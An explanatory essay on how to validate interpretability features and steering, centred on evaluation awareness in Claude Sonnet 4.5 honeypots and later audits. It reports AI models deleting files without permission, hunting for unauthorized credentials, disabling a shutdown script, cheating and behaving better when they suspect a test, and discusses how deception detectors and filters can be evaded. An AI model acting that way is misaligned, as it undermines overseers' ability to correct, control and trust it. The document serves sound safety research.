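Many uses of a feature do not require a full multitrait-multimethod matrix, which can take days to compute. Task success is enough when the task is the intended use and researchers test the feature under the conditions in which people will rely on it. The label has to be right when someone uses it to draw conclusions about untested cases, for example by inferring "this model is honest" from "the deception feature is inactive".

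### Classifiers and steering tools

Suppose a company uses a latent to flag harmful requests. A share π of all requests is harmful. The classifier misses a share *m* of the harmful ones and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest. If a miss costs *c<sub>m</sub>* and a false alarm costs *c<sub>f</sub>*, the expected cost per request is

$$\pi\, m\, c_m + (1 - \pi)\, f\, c_f$$

This sum doesn't depend on the latent's label, so even a latent labelled "chemistry homework" is a good filter if its errors do little harm. The company needs to know *m* and *f* on realistic traffic, including jailbreaks absent from the training data, for both the latent and a plain linear probe, which usually did better in the comparisons described earlier. It can skip steering, written explanations and retraining.

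Attackers complicate this by rewording their requests until some get through. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (December 2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives the example of a lie detector that catches only open admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail on strategic deception. Knowing what a latent responds to helps predict such failures, but the company can also find them by paying people to attack the filter.

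Someone who steers a model needs to know what the intervention does at the strength they plan to use, because choosing it by its label can backfire. Anthropic replayed coding sessions of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from just before the model did something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. Steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, apparently because the model deliberated less, while steering towards frustration or paranoia made them rarer.

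The effect can also change direction with steering strength. In another session, the model was searching for credentials it wasn't authorized to use. Suppressing a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" reduced the searching because the model approached the task by ordinary means. Amplifying the feature also reduced it, because the model refused more often. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the misbehaviour more common, and refusals became the main response only at higher strengths.

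So the developer should test several strengths on prompts like their own, check that the model keeps its other abilities, and compare the result with what they get by just asking the model. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the model normally uses the feature or whether another autoencoder would contain it.

### Audits and scientific claims

In an audit, the feature's label is itself the finding, so readers will act on a claim such as "the model recognises tests" in situations that nobody examined. A false alarm can delay the release of a safe model, but false reassurance is usually more dangerous.

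Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report for a model released in 2025, describes a search for features whose activity had changed during training. Anthropic found none related to deception or secrecy, but noted that this does not rule out strategic deception. The result would be stronger evidence if the auditors had first shown that such features fire when the model does deceive. Without known cases of deception, an auditor can't tell whether deception is absent or the features fail to detect it.

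An auditor therefore needs known cases of the state, near misses such as fiction and honest error, and a second method with different weaknesses. The auditor doesn't need to show that the feature is the best available detector or the model's only representation of the state.

A scientific claim about how a model computes something is the strongest kind on the scale from correlation to identity. If it is wrong, other researchers will build on a false account. Such a claim needs interventions that keep the feature within its normal range, on cases where the behaviour occurs naturally, and evidence that the result does not depend on one autoencoder. Lin and Liu cite experiments by Leask and colleagues, who inserted latents from a large autoencoder into a smaller one for the same model. About a third of the larger autoencoder's latents were absent from the smaller one, and latents from the larger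 one could be broken down into combinations of latents from the smaller one. Anyone who calls a latent a basic unit of the model's computation therefore has to show that the claim holds when the dictionary size changes. Practical comparisons are unnecessary, since a correct account of how a model adds numbers is worth having even if nobody can use it to steer the model.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

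Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in staged tests but often said it was being tested. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model behaved well because it thought it was being tested, including when it didn't say so. The main experiment used 100 honeypots, artificial scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The model misbehaved in none of them and mentioned testing in over 80%.

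Anthropic selected ten sparse autoencoder features and four directions computed from pairs of prompts. The features had labels such as "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities" and "living in a simulation or dream". None of the ten labels refers to testing an AI. The audit's claim is therefore both that each feature responds to what its label describes and that, in a honeypot, this response amounts to treating the situation as a test. The prompt pairs relate more directly to testing. One, for example, contrasts an assistant being tested with one having a conversation.

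Anthropic then steered against each direction, which should make the scenario seem more real to the model.

| Condition | Misaligned actions | Remarks about testing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, no steering | 0% | Over 80% |
| Steering against a chosen direction | 0% to 5% for most, 8–9% at most | Significantly fewer |
| Steering with one of ten random features | 0% | Smaller reduction |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no steering | About 11% | Not the point of comparison |

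The random features are the most important control, because they are evidence against the explanation that any push of this size makes the model misbehave. But there are only ten of them, so by the formula given earlier for random baselines, a feature that beats them all has a p-value of 1/11, or about 0.09. With 100 prompts, a failure rate of 3% is also hard to tell from zero, because if steering made no difference, three failures would all fall on the steered side about one time in eight. Eight failures would all fall there only about once in 300 times, but that result is the largest of 14. The directions together are better evidence than any one of them.

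The random features used as a control had the same length as the ten chosen features, but Anthropic did not standardise the lengths of the four directions from prompt pairs. It also adjusted the steering strengths by hand to make the effects as large as possible without garbling the text. Both choices could make the chosen directions look more special than they are.

Steering raised the rate of misaligned actions from zero to a few percent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but the rate stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime.

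Several rival readings survive these controls:

| Rival reading | Evidence that leaves it open | Test that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Steering makes the model less alert to wrongdoing | The "fake or suspicious content" feature also promotes the word "fraud" | Suppress it while the model reviews genuine fraud cases |
| The model stops treating events as fictional, without any thought of a test | Many of the labels concern fiction or imagination | Use openly fictional scenarios that are plainly not tests |
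| Mentioning the test is what restrains the model | Every direction reduced such remarks | Prevent the remarks without touching the features |
| Steering damages the model's reasoning | In one example, the model deleted files without discussing it | Measure hard, ethically neutral tasks at the same strength |

Anthropic itself raises the last two possibilities. It also considers that a direction might mix awareness with ethics, but thinks this is less likely because the features' examples don't seem to concern ethics. That argument is weaker for the "fake or suspicious content" feature because of the word "fraud", and this feature had some of the strongest effects in a second set of tests.

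To see whether the features matter without steering, Anthropic collected 1,000 answers from an earlier version of the model. Among answers that did not mention testing, the activity of four features predicted good and bad behaviour only slightly better than chance. Anthropic concludes that the features account for a small part of the differences in behaviour. The evidence supports a causal effect of some directions in some honeypots, but it can't show why the model behaved well in any particular answer.

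Google DeepMind's team says the same experiment revealed that Sonnet 4.5 was misaligned roughly 8% of the time. That is about the highest figure from one set of scenarios. It estimates how the model would behave in a real situation only if steering removed the model's belief that it was being tested and changed nothing else relevant.

### What later audits added

*Tim Hua's Shortform* discusses similar steering on Claude Opus 4.5, which reduced remarks about testing but hardly affected misbehaviour. Hua, who has worked on this kind of steering, suggests that a change in training had made the model's good behaviour depend less on thoughts of testing. The result also fits another possibility raised in a reply, that steering changes the model's willingness to mention a test as well as its awareness of one.

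For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a control closer in form to the directions under test. It computed directions from matched sentences unrelated to ethics, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. It also examined ordinary coding sessions and found signs of unspoken test awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns, which suggests that its method rarely produces false positives in such sessions.

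Anthropic compared a probe for test awareness with an activation verbalizer, a tool that describes activations in words, and found that their results correlated only weakly. It illustrated the finding with four cases that both methods flagged. These are the most convincing cases, but they don't help a reader interpret the many transcripts on which the methods differed.

In one training session, the verbalizer's output mentioned grading at about 10% of tokens, but no autoencoder feature for grading appeared. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suspected the autoencoder was too small. That may be right, and a larger autoencoder could test it. Until someone runs that test, the disagreement should count against the finding.

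White-box methods, which examine a model's internals, have since become a routine part of these audits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 places them in a section on how far to trust the alignment assessment. For Mythos 5.2, in November 2026, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. In total, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, which means that the internal evidence links test awareness to something the model chose to do. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

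A behavioural test can supply part of that answer. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) added a line to a honeypot prompt saying that the environment was a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one environment and peralice calls it tentative, but it bears on the same construct and does not depend on any feature's label.

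### Why a feature can fail on the cases that matter

A high average can hide a complete failure on rare cases, as with the hypothetical latent that missed every lie about invoices. An auditor therefore has to score enough of those cases separately. If the feature catches all of 29 independent cases, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 10% of such cases. To lower that limit to 1%, the auditor would need 299 cases without a miss.

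A feature may also track a cue that usually accompanies the concept. *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* describes a small study of this in Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 24, a direction for "being evaluated" had an AUROC of about 0.99 on new questions when the phrases announcing the test were familiar. With new phrases, its AUROC fell to 0.635, about the level of simple controls such as prompt length. The direction at layer 12 scored 0.898 with new phrases. A researcher who picked layer 24 for its high score on familiar phrases would have chosen a poor detector for an audit.

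Steering with the layer 12 direction changed how often the model deliberately underperformed by less than two percentage points, which is no more than random directions could produce. The steering was very weak, so stronger steering might still have an effect.

Auditors also have few real examples of dangerous models, so they stage them, which adds cues that the scenario is artificial. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used probes on Llama 3.3 70B and found that models may recognise many prompts in existing deception datasets as tests. A "deception" feature validated on such prompts could partly be tracking the artificial setting, and might stay inactive when a model lies in a real one. Testing the feature on truthful answers in equally artificial scenarios would show whether it tracks the setting.

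Further training can also undo a validation. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features in Mythos Preview often changed over the later stages of training, so a test on an early version is weak evidence about the released model.

### Usefulness, exploration and shared benchmarks

Researchers disagree about how the field should protect itself from such mistakes. Google DeepMind's team trusts tests of usefulness on real tasks, because the results can contradict what the researcher hopes to find. It bases this view mainly on its own experience. In 2024 it judged autoencoders by how well they rebuilt activations at a given sparsity. The scores improved, but it was unclear what a better score implied. The team learned more from practical tests, such as its comparison of latents with ordinary probes.

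The team also tries simple methods first. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. To find out why, the researchers read its written reasoning without examining any features. They concluded that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish its task and to allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took precedence, it always complied. By November 2026, Barez and colleagues had listed pragmatic interpretability as one of six orientations in the field, alongside the more ambitious aim of complete understanding.

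Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic defend open-ended qualitative work. They argue that a field still working out its goals needs to explore before it commits to fixed metrics, because a metric measures only what people have already thought to look for. Anthropic found the "fake or suspicious content" feature through a broad comparison of two versions of Sonnet 4.5, not through a benchmark. Jack Lindsey, whose team did that work, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research. Open-ended work can go on for months without producing anything, so DeepMind's team sets itself a time limit, often two weeks, before it looks for a task on which the new idea makes a difference.

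Others put more trust in causal tests and shared benchmarks. Without a shared benchmark, a famous laboratory gets attention for almost anything it publishes, and an unknown group with a better method may never be noticed. Causal tests can mislead because a flexible enough search can find apparent structure even in a random network. The best version of this view therefore requires a finding to predict the results of interventions on new cases. AxBench is a shared benchmark, but as its steering scores showed, winning a benchmark can be weak evidence that a label is right.

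Much of this dispute is about priorities. DeepMind's team and Lindsey's both explore and test, and they differ mainly over when to start testing. DeepMind's "proxy tasks", which stand in for the real goal, can include testing any falsifiable prediction drawn from an explanation. One such task could test whether a "deception" feature ignores sarcasm, and running it would be consistent with the other two views.

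The views differ on meaning when usefulness is the standard for an audit. Some of a filter's errors come to light, but nobody knows how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real situations. Usefulness can't validate the label there, because researchers can't check whether steering against test awareness gave the right rate. They can make that kind of check when they know the answer, as in an experiment DeepMind's team cites, where one group trained a model to have a hidden goal and others tried to find it without being told what it was.

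Causal tests also leave open what should count as an explanation. If an intervention works through a pathway that no ordinary input activates, as in the dispute over interpretability illusions, researchers still have to decide whether that pathway belongs in an explanation of the model, and they can't settle this with benchmark scores.

### A reporting checklist

Lin and Liu take their disclosure norm from econometrics, where researchers are expected to state the assumptions behind a causal claim. The checklist below extends that idea to the four uses. A dash means a reviewer should not penalise the work for omitting that item. If an audit or a scientific paper lacks a required item, the reviewer can ask for it or for a weaker claim, such as "steering along this direction changed behaviour in 8 of 100 scenarios".

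| The authors report | Filter | Steering tool | Audit | Scientific claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The intended use and the exact claim it depends on | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How many features and settings they tried, and on which data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Results on fresh data that match the conditions of the claim | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A comparison with a plain probe or a prompt | Yes | Yes | – | – |
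| Separate results on the rare cases that matter, with their number | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Effects on other behaviour at every strength used | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random directions of equal size, chosen by an equal search | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Results on near misses, and the rival labels that remain | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence from unsteered behaviour and from a second method | – | – | Yes | Yes |
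| The assumptions behind any causal claim, and a result that would refute it | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the finding survives retraining and a change of dictionary size | – | – | – | Yes |
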